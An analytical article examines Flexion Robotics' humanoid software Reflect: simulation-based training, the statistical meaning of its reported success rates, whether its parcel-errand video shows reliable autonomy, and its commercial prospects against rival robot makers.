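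Flexion has also applied real-to-sim to buildings. Niantic Spatial (2026), a company that makes digital copies of real places, described the method in a July 2026 post written with Flexion. Someone walks through a building for a few minutes with a 360-degree camera. Software uses the video to build a realistic picture of the rooms and the solid surfaces that the simulated robot can bump into. The two have to match, because if a wall's solid surface is a few centimetres from where the wall appears, the policy learns the wrong distance.

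Flexion trained a navigation policy in simulated copies of its Zurich office and a Niantic Spatial office. The policy uses ordinary colour images and sends a walking speed and direction to a separate policy that moves the legs. In simulation, it reached its target in 97.8 percent of 1,024 attempts in the Flexion office and 75.0 percent in the Niantic Spatial office, which was harder. A policy using depth images succeeded in 93.8 and 70.9 percent of attempts, respectively.

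The colour policy's advantage may have little to do with colour images, because it was tested in the same copy of the building where it had trained, while the depth policy had trained in an artificial world without textures. A depth policy trained in the scanned offices would have been a fairer comparison, but the post doesn't include one.

The colour policy also worked on a real robot in a real office without further training. It handled rearranged furniture and avoided a tripod and a sheet of glass that were not in the scan. Niantic Spatial says the colour policy performed about as well as the depth policy during normal navigation, but gives no success rate for the real robot.

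Flexion published the video of the parcel errand three weeks before this post, so it had a detailed simulated copy of at least part of its office at around that time. The company has not disclosed whether the robot in the video used a policy trained in that copy. If it did, the policy had already been trained on those rooms through a huge number of simulated attempts, and the errand would be weaker evidence that Reflect can find its way around an unfamiliar building. Such training would still be a sensible way to prepare a robot for a customer's site.

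### Simulation or human demonstrations

Rudin argues that recording demonstrations for every task, building and type of robot would take too much work, and that robots can use simulation to practise recoveries that would be impractical to demonstrate. Both arguments are strong for walking. The 2021 training run produced over 800 hours of practice in less than 20 minutes, and a person with a headset could hardly react fast enough to show how a humanoid should catch itself on a stair.

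The case for training in simulation is weaker for the hands. A recording from a real robot already reflects the correct friction, motor delay and softness of the cardboard. In simulation, developers would have to model the box, the foil bags and the robot's fingers well enough for the grasp to work on real ones. Kim and colleagues note that complex contact also takes more computation to simulate. Although their own work is on simulated training, they credit large-scale imitation of real-world data with impressive results, and recommend reinforcement learning in simulation when good demonstrations are missing or insufficient.

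However, *Isaac Lab* notes that real recordings mostly cover normal conditions, since collisions and broken hardware are dangerous to reproduce. Nvidia's simulator also includes tools for recording demonstrations with virtual-reality headsets, so developers don't have to rely on only one method.

Flexion doesn't rely on simulation alone. Rudin concedes that simulation "doesn't replace real-world data", and The Robot Report wrote in November 2025 that the company used real data to close specific gaps, including by fine-tuning version 0's vision-language-action model for unusual real situations. Flexion has not disclosed how much real data it uses, or whether any of it comes from people steering a robot through unpacking a box.

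Recent experiments mostly favour combining examples with practice. In Rudin and colleagues' parkour tests, reinforcement learning from scratch was slow to learn anything and never solved some terrains, while copying alone left the policy unreliable. Copying followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The examples came from simulated specialists, though, so the tests don't show whether human demonstrations would have worked better or worse. The FetchMan robot, which learned in the same order, shows that training in simulation can also work for grasping real objects. In Physical Intelligence's Recap, the model practises on real robots, which avoids the gap between simulation and reality but loses the speed of running thousands of simulated copies at once.

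The most direct test of Rudin's argument would compare simulated and teleoperated data produced with equal effort for the same task, but none of these experiments makes that comparison. For the parcel errand, simulation was probably enough to train the walking and much of the navigation. If Flexion needed human demonstrations anywhere, it was most likely for opening the box and taking out the snacks.

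## What the reported success rates show

Flexion's reported success rates come from two tests. On the 16-step internal evaluation, the mission controller completed 38 percent of missions before reinforcement learning and 90 percent afterwards. At a conference in June 2026, the company's robots reportedly succeeded in more than 95 percent of 300 trials. Neither figure is a success rate for the parcel errand, which the public has seen the robot complete once.

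### How errors add up

If all 16 steps are equally hard and independent of one another, the completion rate C of the whole mission gives the success rate p of a single step:

p = C^(1/16)

A completion rate of 38 percent corresponds to a success rate of 94.1 percent per step, and 90 percent corresponds to 99.3 percent. The controller went from failing about one step in 17 to failing about one in 150.

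Retries could explain all of this. Let d be the share of failed steps that the controller notices and repeats once, with the same chance of success as before. The success rate per step is then

s = p + (1 − p) × d × p

If p is 94.1 percent and the controller detects every failure, s is about 99.7 percent and the robot finishes about 95 percent of its missions. That is more than Flexion reports, so reinforcement learning could have produced the gain just by training the controller to detect failures and retry. But to reach 90 percent through retries alone, the controller would need to detect about 94 percent of failures. If it detected half of them, the robot would finish only about 60 percent of its missions.

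The calculation assumes that second attempts work as often as first ones, which is doubtful given some of the problems Flexion acknowledges. Some objects remain hard to grasp, according to eWeek, and a bag that slips out of the robot's hand once will probably slip again. If second attempts worked only half the time, the completion rate would be 62 percent instead of 95, even if the controller noticed every failure. Flexion also acknowledges that the controller can misread images, which lowers d, and that Reflect can't recover from every kind of failure, so some steps get no second attempt.

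The steps are unlikely to be equally hard, either. Epoch AI notes that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. A mission with 15 steps at 99.5 percent and one at 41 percent would also succeed 38 percent of the time. One retry per step would then raise completion to only 65 percent, and engineers would do better to work on the weak step. Flexion could show which case applies by publishing the success rate of each step.

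The number of steps in a task depends partly on how finely the developer divides it. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that Figure AI counted 61 separate actions in its four-minute dishwasher demonstration. If Flexion had divided its test that finely, the same 90 percent completion rate would mean a 99.8 percent success rate per action. Completion rates for whole missions are therefore easier to compare than success rates per step, provided the missions are similar.

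### How many runs

A success rate from a few runs can be far from the true one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate how far. For n runs, of which a share p̂ succeeded, it goes from the lower to the upper value of

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With z = 1.96, this gives a 95 percent interval, meaning that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. These are the intervals for a robot that completes 90 percent of its runs:

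| Runs | Completed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Flexion hasn't disclosed how many runs it made. If both controllers had the same number of runs and Flexion rounded to the nearest percent, the smallest test that could produce both 38 and 90 percent is 21 runs per controller, with 8 completed before reinforcement learning and 19 after it. The 95 percent confidence intervals would then be 21 to 59 percent and 71 to 97 percent. They don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real even with so few runs. But a true completion rate of 71 percent would be much less useful to a customer than one of 90 percent.

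Tests with few trials are common in robotics because every run takes time and hardware. Nvidia reports that its COMPASS navigation software succeeded in around 80 percent of 20 real-world trials. If that means 16 successes, the 95 percent confidence interval is 58 to 92 percent. Nvidia at least gives the number of trials, so readers can calculate this interval.

When a robot never fails in n runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, or 3 percent for the reported 100 stair traversals.

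These intervals account only for chance variation between runs. If Flexion put the same box in the same place for every run, even 1,000 runs would measure only how well Reflect handles that box in that place.

### The 300 trials in Vienna

The claim of a success rate above 95 percent comes from Flexion's account on X, according to RobotToday's *Flexion Robotics demonstrates fully autonomous humanoid with over 95% success rate*. The trials reportedly took place at ICRA 2026, a large robotics research conference. The Israeli outlet Kikar HaShabbat also reports the figure in *בדרך למשרד* ("On the way to the office"). Neither outlet quotes the post, names the task or explains what counted as a success.

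RobotToday dates the trials to 9 to 11 June, but the conference ran from 1 to 5 June, according to Texas Robotics, a research group at the University of Texas, and humanoid.guide's *ICRA 2026 Vienna* (2026). Flexion did have a stand there, number 089 on the floor plan in IEEE ICRA's *Hall B Overview* (2026). RobotToday may have the wrong week, or may have confused the post's date with the trial dates. The mistake is a good reason not to rely on RobotToday for the details, though it doesn't make the result false.

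The number of trials makes it very unlikely that the robot was doing the parcel errand. At 300 trials in three days, one robot working eight hours a day would have less than five minutes for each trial, including the time to put everything back. The errand alone took four minutes, and it needs a staircase and an elevator. Flexion probably showed a much shorter task that fits on an exhibition stand.

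A success rate above 95 percent in 300 trials means at least 286 successes, which gives a confidence interval of 92 to 97 percent. Flexion therefore ran enough trials to estimate the rate, but details of what the robot did in them are missing. For example, it is unclear whether a grasp that worked on the third attempt counted as a success, or whether the company left out trials that staff stopped early.

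It also matters who puts the objects back between attempts. *Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a vision-language-action model for long periods of operation, criticises tests that give the robot one attempt from a carefully prepared starting position. In continuous work, the starting positions drift and small errors build up until somebody has to step in.

A robot that succeeds at a short task 95 percent of the time would complete sixteen such tasks in a row only 44 percent of the time. The 90 percent success rate in the internal test is therefore a stronger result than 95 percent on a short task, if the test was realistic.

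In Flexion's favour, failures are harder to hide from visitors at a stand than from viewers of a film, and more than 8,000 roboticists attended the conference. A count of successes and failures by someone who watched for an afternoon would be better evidence than the company's post.

### Whether a person steered the robot

A film can't settle whether the robot works without human steering. IEEE Spectrum notes that even roboticists can find it hard to tell whether a human is involved. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that human operators steered 1X's humanoid NEO through large parts of its launch videos, and that many people felt betrayed when they found out.

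Flexion's denial is unusually specific. Rudin says there was no teleoperation, scripted sequence or off-camera correction. This is probably true, because he said it under his own name and TechSpot reports that Flexion works with several robot manufacturers, who would soon notice if the software needed an operator. But TechSpot and eWeek are repeating the company's account, and neither describes watching the robot do the errand.

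### Whether the video shows a typical run

There is almost no evidence of how reliably the robot completes the errand. A robot that finishes 38 percent of its missions has a 91 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. Even a robot that succeeds once in 20 attempts would very likely complete a run worth filming within 60 attempts, which would take four hours of running time plus resets. The video therefore shows that Reflect could complete the errand, but not whether the system is reliable or the crew filmed many attempts.

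The internal test makes it more likely that the run was typical, but only if the errand was about as hard as the test. Rudin also writes that the robot adapted when things didn't go exactly as expected. This suggests the run included a recovery, though he doesn't describe what went wrong.

To judge a robot video, viewers need to know the playback speed, whether the film joins several runs, how many attempts came before, and whether the robot relied on outside computers or positioning equipment. Rudin gives the running time, which doesn't answer most of these questions. Epoch AI considers a one-hour uncut film of Figure's robot handling packages notable because most demonstrations are short and heavily edited. The film also shows failures and how the robot recovered from them.

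### Whether the robot had practised there

The building was probably familiar to the robot, since Flexion had trained a navigation policy in a simulated copy of its office and would have had good reason to use that policy for the errand.

Much less is public about the objects. Flexion could have trained Reflect on the same parcel, snacks and drawer, on similar ones, or on neither. Rudin says the system works within a defined set of tasks, and Chip.pl reports that it doesn't yet offer universal autonomy. That set presumably included fetching and unpacking a parcel, since Flexion chose this errand.

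### Whether Reflect works in a new building

Flexion has not shown the robot completing an errand in a building that was new to it. The closest evidence is a simulated test of the navigation policy that used depth images. After training in an artificial world, the policy usually found its way around simulated copies of the Flexion and Niantic Spatial offices, though less reliably in the Niantic Spatial copy. The test didn't involve unpacking a box.

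Handling objects will probably carry over to new settings less well than walking. Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, says even the best recent demonstrations might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he estimates that each step towards handling more varied situations takes about ten times as much data. Simulation makes that data easier to produce, though it helps less with soft bags than with doors and stairs.

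Epoch AI's rule is that nobody should assume a robot can handle new objects or places unless its developers have shown that it can. This rule makes sense for Reflect, especially since Flexion plans to add more varied skills and better recovery. Rudin calls long missions "still an unsolved engineering problem".

### What other robots do reliably

Other robots provide a rough check on whether Flexion's numbers are plausible. In February 2026, Epoch AI assessed 14 robot tasks on reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new settings, and put each into one of five classes. "Early research stage" means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in lab" means most of the task works in controlled conditions. The last two classes are pilot deployment and production deployment. None of the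 tasks matches the parcel errand, but several are close to parts of it.

| Part of the errand | Closest task assessed | Epoch AI's class |
|---|---|---|
| Using doors and elevators | Transporting a person through a building | Pilot deployment |
| Picking up the parcel | Picking items of varied weight and fragility | Production deployment |
| Putting the snacks away | Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab |
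| The errand as a whole | Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab |

The best results come from places that suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stores warehouse items, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle something. Robots that move between floors mostly work in buildings they already have maps of. Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.5 model can tidy bedrooms in homes it wasn't trained in, though it often fails on the first try.

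Taking out the trash rates lower because it combines several of these abilities. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics used an elevator to carry a bag out of a building, but it was about ten times slower than a person, and human operators had to take over in many unusual cases. If Flexion's account is accurate, its errand went well beyond this, since the robot also used stairs and unpacked a box.

The roboticists whom Epoch AI interviewed put reliability in warehouse picking above 99 percent, and possibly at 99.9. Flexion's 90 percent success rate implies about 99.3 percent per step. If the test used a physical robot, its average step would be about as reliable as a commercial warehouse robot at its single task. That is possible if many of the steps are easy or include several tries. The success rate is easier to believe if the test took place in a simulation where the skills rarely fail.

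Robots are improving quickly, so parts of the assessment may already be out of date. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of them, including spreading peanut butter and opening a lock with a key. But their success rate on these tasks averaged only around 52 percent, according to Epoch AI. The parcel video is evidence that Flexion's robot completed the errand once, but not that it can do so reliably.

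### A test that would settle the open questions

Rudin's proposed benchmark is whether a user can give a robot an objective, walk away and trust it to finish. To test this properly, people outside Flexion would have to choose the buildings, buy the parcels and write the instructions after the company had handed over its final software.

Flexion could run 100 missions in its office with familiar objects, 100 there with new objects, and 100 in buildings it had never scanned. If the robot completed 90 percent of missions with familiar objects and 75 percent with new ones, the difference would be 15 percentage points, give or take 10, so 100 runs of each would be enough to detect it. With 20 runs of each, the margin of error would be 23 points and the result would be inconclusive.

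The missions in new buildings should cover ten buildings with ten runs each. A hundred runs in one building would give a precise result only for that building, which might have unusually easy doors. Flexion could have a fixed time to prepare in each building, perhaps an hour to walk through with a camera, because a real customer would probably allow that.

A mission should count as complete only if every item is in the right drawer, the drawer is closed, nothing is damaged and nobody has touched or steered the robot. The evaluators would have to count every attempt, including those they stopped for safety, and publish uncut video with the result of each step. To rule out steering, they could disconnect the robot from the network. If Reflect depends on outside computers, they would have to record its network traffic instead. Some missions should run back to back without a reset, so that the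 robot has to start each one from wherever it finished the last.

Flexion could show how much of the result comes from its training by repeating part of the test with other mission controllers on the same robot. The obvious candidates are the version without reinforcement learning and a current general model. At ten minutes per run, the 300 main missions would take about 50 hours, which is a lot of work but manageable for a company that has raised $50 million.

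The closest existing model for such a test is RoboArena, a community-run service that evaluates robot policies. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments of this kind because they need fewer expensive runs. However, a tournament produces a ranking, and a customer also needs to know how often the best system fails. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena but often didn't complete their assigned evaluations. Paid evaluators with no robot software of their own would be a safer choice for testing Reflect.

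## From a demonstration to paid work

Flexion plans to charge a yearly licence fee for each robot that runs its software, according to 24sata. The robots could be humanoids, machines on wheels or systems with several arms. In the conference conversation on Dailymotion, Rudin said that robot makers put Flexion's models on their machines and deploy them for their own tasks. Flexion's direct customers are therefore mostly companies that build robots, and those companies still have to find customers who will pay for work such as fetching parcels.

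### Money and customers

Flexion raised $50 million in November 2025, in a round led by the investment firm DST Global Partners, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Robotics Software Startup Flexion Raises $50m Series A to Power Humanoid Autonomy*. Nvidia's venture arm also took part. Flexion had raised $7.35 million in an earlier round that year. Some rivals have raised far more. Physical Intelligence had recently raised $600 million, and Figure AI has raised about $1.9 billion in total, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*.

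Bilanz reports that Flexion is aiming for revenue of 3.5 million francs in 2026 and will not make a profit in the next three years. The target is about 81,000 francs for each of its 43 employees, which probably doesn't cover their salaries. If each employee cost 200,000 francs a year, including equipment, Flexion would lose about 5 million francs a year. It could afford that for several years at its current size, but it plans to hire, buy more robots and computing power, and open an office in the United States.

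Flexion hasn't published its licence fee. If it charged 10,000 francs per robot a year, it would need 350 licensed robots to reach its target from licences alone. That would be a lot in the current market. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids last year but only a few thousand are actually working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Much of Flexion's revenue in 2026 therefore probably comes from pilots or development work for robot makers.

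Those robot makers are hard to identify. The Robot Report wrote in November 2025 that Flexion was already working with "major OEM partners", meaning equipment manufacturers, but did not name them. Flexion apparently still hadn't named a paying customer or a commercial site by early December 2026. Robot makers may well have asked for secrecy, but without names, a potential buyer has nobody to ask how well the software works.

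Autonomique (2026), which also sells software for different makers' robots, has publicly reported more commercial progress than Flexion. It named the Canadian car-parts supplier F&P Mfg. as a customer. A paid pilot began there in autumn 2025, with a two-armed robot on wheels assembling chassis and suspension parts. By June 2026 the companies were preparing to move it to a live production line. These details come from Autonomique's own press release, though it includes a statement from F&P's general manager.

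Rudin also wants to start in industry. He considers factories and warehouses technically easier than homes, and says workers often leave the most repetitive jobs there within weeks. He expects robots across the industry to be moving boxes in factories by the end of 2026, with a few engineers watching them. He concedes this won't make economic sense yet, and expects the engineers to become unnecessary in 2027 or 2028.

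### Moving the software to another body

A fee per robot makes sense only if Flexion can adapt its software to each new model cheaply enough. If adaptation cost 500,000 francs and the yearly fee were 10,000 francs per robot, Flexion would need two and a half years to recover the cost with 20 robots in use, or about five weeks with 500.

The mission controller should need the least work, because the steps of an errand stay the same. Developers still have to update its list of skills if the new robot can't do everything the old one could. They may also have to train it on images taken from the new robot's camera height, since a drawer that looks open from above can look shut from lower down.

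The motion layer depends much more on the body, especially the hands. Each hand on Xpeng's humanoid IRON can move in 21 independent ways, according to Live Science, while a simple gripper only opens and closes. A network trained to control one can't directly control the other. Developers can keep the part of the model that processes images and language and retrain the part that produces movement, but they also need to find new ways for the robot to grasp objects. A gripper may hold the parcel well but lift a cardboard flap poorly.

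The whole-body controller needs the most retraining. For example, a robot whose thigh and shin are each 40 centimetres long has to bend its knee about 83 degrees to lift its foot 20 centimetres straight up towards its hip. If a smaller robot with 30-centimetre segments copies that angle, its foot rises only 15 centimetres and hits a 20-centimetre step. To reach 20 centimetres, it would have to bend its knee about 96 degrees. If the joint stops at 90, the robot would have to swing its leg outwards or lean to one side, and the controller would have to learn a different movement.

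A robot's mass also affects how far a load shifts its balance. The 3.5 kg box that moves a 35 kg robot's centre of mass forward by 2.7 cm would move that of the 61 kg Figure 03 by only 1.6 cm, so a controller that had learned to lean back for the lighter robot would make the Figure 03 lean back too far.

Stair-climbing experiments with Unitree's G1 suggest that training on a new robot body may take only hours. Measuring the new motors and sensors, correcting the simulator and testing on the real machine are likely to take longer. Flexion has advertised for a robotics engineer to help close the gap between simulation and reality, so this work still requires people.

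Developers can reduce the work by training one policy on many simulated bodies with different leg lengths, masses and joint limits. The policy is then more likely to work on a body it hasn't controlled before, or at least gives developers a good starting point. Flexion has not disclosed whether it does this.

Flexion also has not publicly shown the parcel errand, or another mission of similar length, on more than one model of robot. The errand used a modified Unitree, and The Robot Report's photograph from November 2025 also appears to show a Unitree. Rudin used the same training method on many kinds of robot during his doctorate, which makes the company's plan believable, but transferring a method is easier than transferring a finished system. eWeek advises buyers to look for evidence that models transfer across robot bodies. Flexion could provide it by repeating the errand on another maker's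 robot and publishing which layers it retrained and how long that took.

### Whether robot makers need a software supplier

Rudin's main argument for staying out of hardware is scale. He says start-ups, including his own, have no idea how to build a million machines, while the car industry already has the factories and suppliers. Flexion could also learn from more robots than it could afford to build.

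Falling prices support his argument. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, according to the Hindustan Times. If many companies can make a decent body cheaply, customers will have more reason to choose a robot for its software.

In Swissinfo's *A new generation of robots is taking shape in Switzerland*, Robert MacKenzie, a partner at the Zurich investment firm Ellipsis Venture, makes a similar argument about Swiss start-ups in general. He thinks they should solve specific problems in the supply chain instead of competing with mass producers of complete robots. His model is ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the most advanced chip-making machines. Flexion's position is weaker than ASML's, though, because chip makers can't easily build ASML's machines themselves, while several robot makers already write their own software.

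Figure AI and Xpeng both do so. Wandercraft (2026), which makes the industrial humanoid Calvin-40, says it wants to keep its operating data and development in-house and avoid depending on any single technology supplier. This seriously weakens Flexion's argument about data. Robot makers that share their data help Flexion improve a product it also sells to their competitors, so the best-placed makers have the strongest reason to refuse to share.

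George Chowdhury, an analyst at the consultancy ABI Research, agrees with Flexion that the AI models matter more than the robot bodies, but says the company will need close partnerships with hardware makers and will face significant competition. The partnerships matter partly because Flexion's controller sends commands to individual motors, so it needs low-level access and accurate information about how the motors behave. A maker could withdraw that access, or change a motor without warning and make the simulated training less accurate. If a robot then fell, the two companies would have to work out which was responsible.

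Some software companies deal with this by working with one manufacturer over a long period. For example, Kawasaki Robotics and the software company Dexterity expanded their collaboration on warehouse robots in June 2026 (Kawasaki Robotics, 2026). Such partnerships make integration easier, but a software company that depends on one or two partners loses some of the advantage of being independent.

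Flexion could also face competition from companies that don't make robots. As general models such as OpenAI's Astra get better at planning, robot makers may need to buy only the lower layers from Flexion, or may combine a general model with their own controller.

Chowdhury says bluntly, "There isn't really a market here". Jacobs reports this to mean that humanoids in general may struggle to sell without software for complex, multi-step work. This is a short-term problem for Flexion, which can't collect licence fees until other companies sell robots. It is also a reason to build something like Reflect, provided it works.

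The consultancy ABI Research estimates that robot foundation models, the large models that give robots general abilities, could be a $150 billion market by 2036. The press reports don't include the assumptions behind this estimate. It is also unclear whether the figure counts models that robot makers build for their own use, which would not bring revenue to a company like Flexion.

Flexion may need more money well before then. MacKenzie expects investment in robotics to level off, shift towards deployment or even fall in 2027, as investors realise how hard the field is. That would make it harder for a company that expects at least three years without profit to raise money, especially if it still had no customer to show investors.

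### Robots already at work

The largest comparison below involves Stretch, Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot. Figure's run was a company test, and the project by the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik is still a plan.

| Work | Volume | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flexion's errand | One published run | An office with doors, stairs and an elevator |
| Stretch | More than 50 million boxes so far, now about 800,000 a week | Trailers and containers at customers' sites |
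| Figure's package sorting | More than 28,000 packages in a run of over 24 hours | Small packages at a conveyor belt |
| GXO and Apptronik | Up to 1,000 robots over four years | Working warehouses, if trials succeed |

Stretch's customers include DHL, Gap and Maersk, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Boston Dynamics' *Warehouse Robotics* describes trailers holding thousands of 50-pound (23 kg) boxes, with temperatures above 100°F (38°C) inside. Each box weighs more than six times the upper limit that Flexion gives for Reflect.

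But Stretch does one kind of job on flat ground. When Boston Dynamics introduced it in 2021, it couldn't climb stairs or open doors (The Next Web, 2021), and its job doesn't require either. Flexion's robot had to do both, then find an empty drawer and put several different items in it.

Stretch's history is also awkward for makers of humanoids. Boston Dynamics says it had the idea for a warehouse robot after customers responded to a 2016 video of its humanoid Atlas lifting boxes. The video helped the company find real demand, but a machine without legs turned out to meet it better.

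Figure's package run is closer to Flexion's errand because it used humanoids. Fox News reports that three of them picked up small packages, found the barcodes and placed the packages face down on a conveyor belt. Figure had planned to stop after eight hours but kept going. The robots averaged roughly one package every three seconds, and Figure says they worked at close to human speed. A separate contest between a person and Figure's robots was surprisingly close, according to Robots-Blog's *SpikerBot by Backyard Brains Lets Kids Build Brain-Controlled Robots with Neural Networks*.

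Figure has shown endurance, which a four-minute errand can't test. Its software can also reset a robot that gets stuck, and another robot can take over if one needs maintenance. But the robots repeated one short task in one place, so a mistake with one package had little effect on the next, whereas a dropped parcel in Flexion's errand could have ruined every later step.

GXO and Apptronik plan to test the humanoid Apollo on picking, packing, sorting and moving containers (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The trials begin in 2027, and the first deployment should follow in North America late that year. The larger rollout depends on meeting agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. Flexion's errand combines more kinds of action than any one of these jobs, but GXO's targets are a better test of whether a business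 would pay for the robot.

Even companies with signed contracts have had little paid work for their humanoids so far. Agility Robotics, which Nexithon Technologies credits with the longest commercial record in the field, had revenue of $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. It has commitments for nine facilities, but its flagship customer has only three robots, and an order for 1,000 more, worth $300 million, comes from a related company. Boston Dynamics (2026) planned to deploy Atlas at two places that year, one of which was Hyundai, its owner.

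Many of the machines closest to ordinary paid work have wheels, including Stretch and the robot in Autonomique's pilot. Rudin agrees that wheels are fine where the ground is flat. So climbing stairs, one of the most impressive parts of the errand, may add little value for Flexion's first industrial customers. They would probably care more about whether Reflect can carry boxes all day, and Flexion has not shown that it can.

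### Speed, batteries and the cost of a failed errand

Four minutes is probably not much longer than a person would need to fetch and unpack a parcel on another floor. Failures are likely to matter more than a minute's difference in speed. Suppose the errand takes a person 4 minutes, and after each failed attempt someone spends 10 minutes finding the robot and finishing the job. At a 90 percent completion rate, staff would spend an average of 1 minute per errand dealing with failures, so the robot would save them 3 minutes. At 38 percent, they would spend 6.2 minutes, which is longer than doing the errand themselves. The robot would save time only if it completed more than 60 percent of its errands.

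In an office that gets 20 parcels a day, the 90 percent robot would save only one hour of work a day, or 250 hours over a year's 250 working days. A humanoid from a large Chinese manufacturer costs around $50,000, according to the Hindustan Times. If it lasted three years and the software cost $10,000 a year, each hour saved would cost about $107, before repairs and electricity. If the robot could do enough other jobs to save 1,500 hours a year, the cost would fall to about $18 an hour. This lower hourly cost is the best commercial argument for general-purpose software, since an office is unlikely to buy a humanoid just for its parcels.

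The calculation assumes that nobody watches the robot, which is why Rudin's timetable for removing the engineers matters so much.

Batteries limit how long a robot can work without a break. Figure 03 runs for 5 hours on a 2.3-kilowatt-hour pack, according to Sacra. That would be enough for 75 four-minute errands, more than most offices need, but it wouldn't last a normal factory shift. A larger battery adds weight, which makes the robot use more energy. Factories can swap batteries or rotate robots, although spare robots raise the cost. Flexion has not published the battery life of its modified Unitree robot.

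Repairs are harder to estimate because so few humanoids have worked for long. Wires inside the joints eventually break from repeated bending. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, the Hindustan Times reports. If a robot sorted packages at Figure's overall pace of 28,000 a day and bent a wire once per package, the wire would reach 20 million bends in about two years. At four bends per package, it would get there in about six months. Flexion doesn't build the wires, but customers will still judge its software partly by how often the whole robot is out of service.

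### Safety rules for a robot that can fall

A standing humanoid collapses without power, so an ordinary emergency stop, which cuts power, could make it fall on someone. If a 35 kg robot's centre of mass drops 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 206 joules, as much energy as a 10 kg weight dropped from just over two metres. A fall on a staircase could release much more.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still a working draft in 2025, and its status as of December 2026 is unclear. Without a finished standard, each maker has to do more to show that its robot is safe, and customers have no common test to ask for.

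Existing rules are easier to apply to robots that don't have to balance on legs. Embodied AI (2026), another Swiss company, chose wheels for its factory humanoid AIR partly for stability. It put the heavy motors in the torso and gave the robot light arms that yield on contact. The company designed AIR under ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, and plans to obtain in 2027 the CE marking that most machinery needs for sale in the European Union. Light arms reduce the harm from a collision, but they wouldn't protect people from a whole robot falling down the stairs.

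Agility's kneeling humanoid, which Tangermann describes, reduces that risk, but kneeling would slow errands in a busy office. If a robot met six people during a four-minute errand and knelt for 20 seconds each time, the errand would take six minutes.

A factory can avoid many of these encounters by keeping people out of the robot's area, which is another good reason for Flexion to start in industry. But if a company has to fence off its robots, wheeled machines or fixed arms may do the job more cheaply. Legs are most useful in buildings with stairs, where people are also most likely to be in the way.
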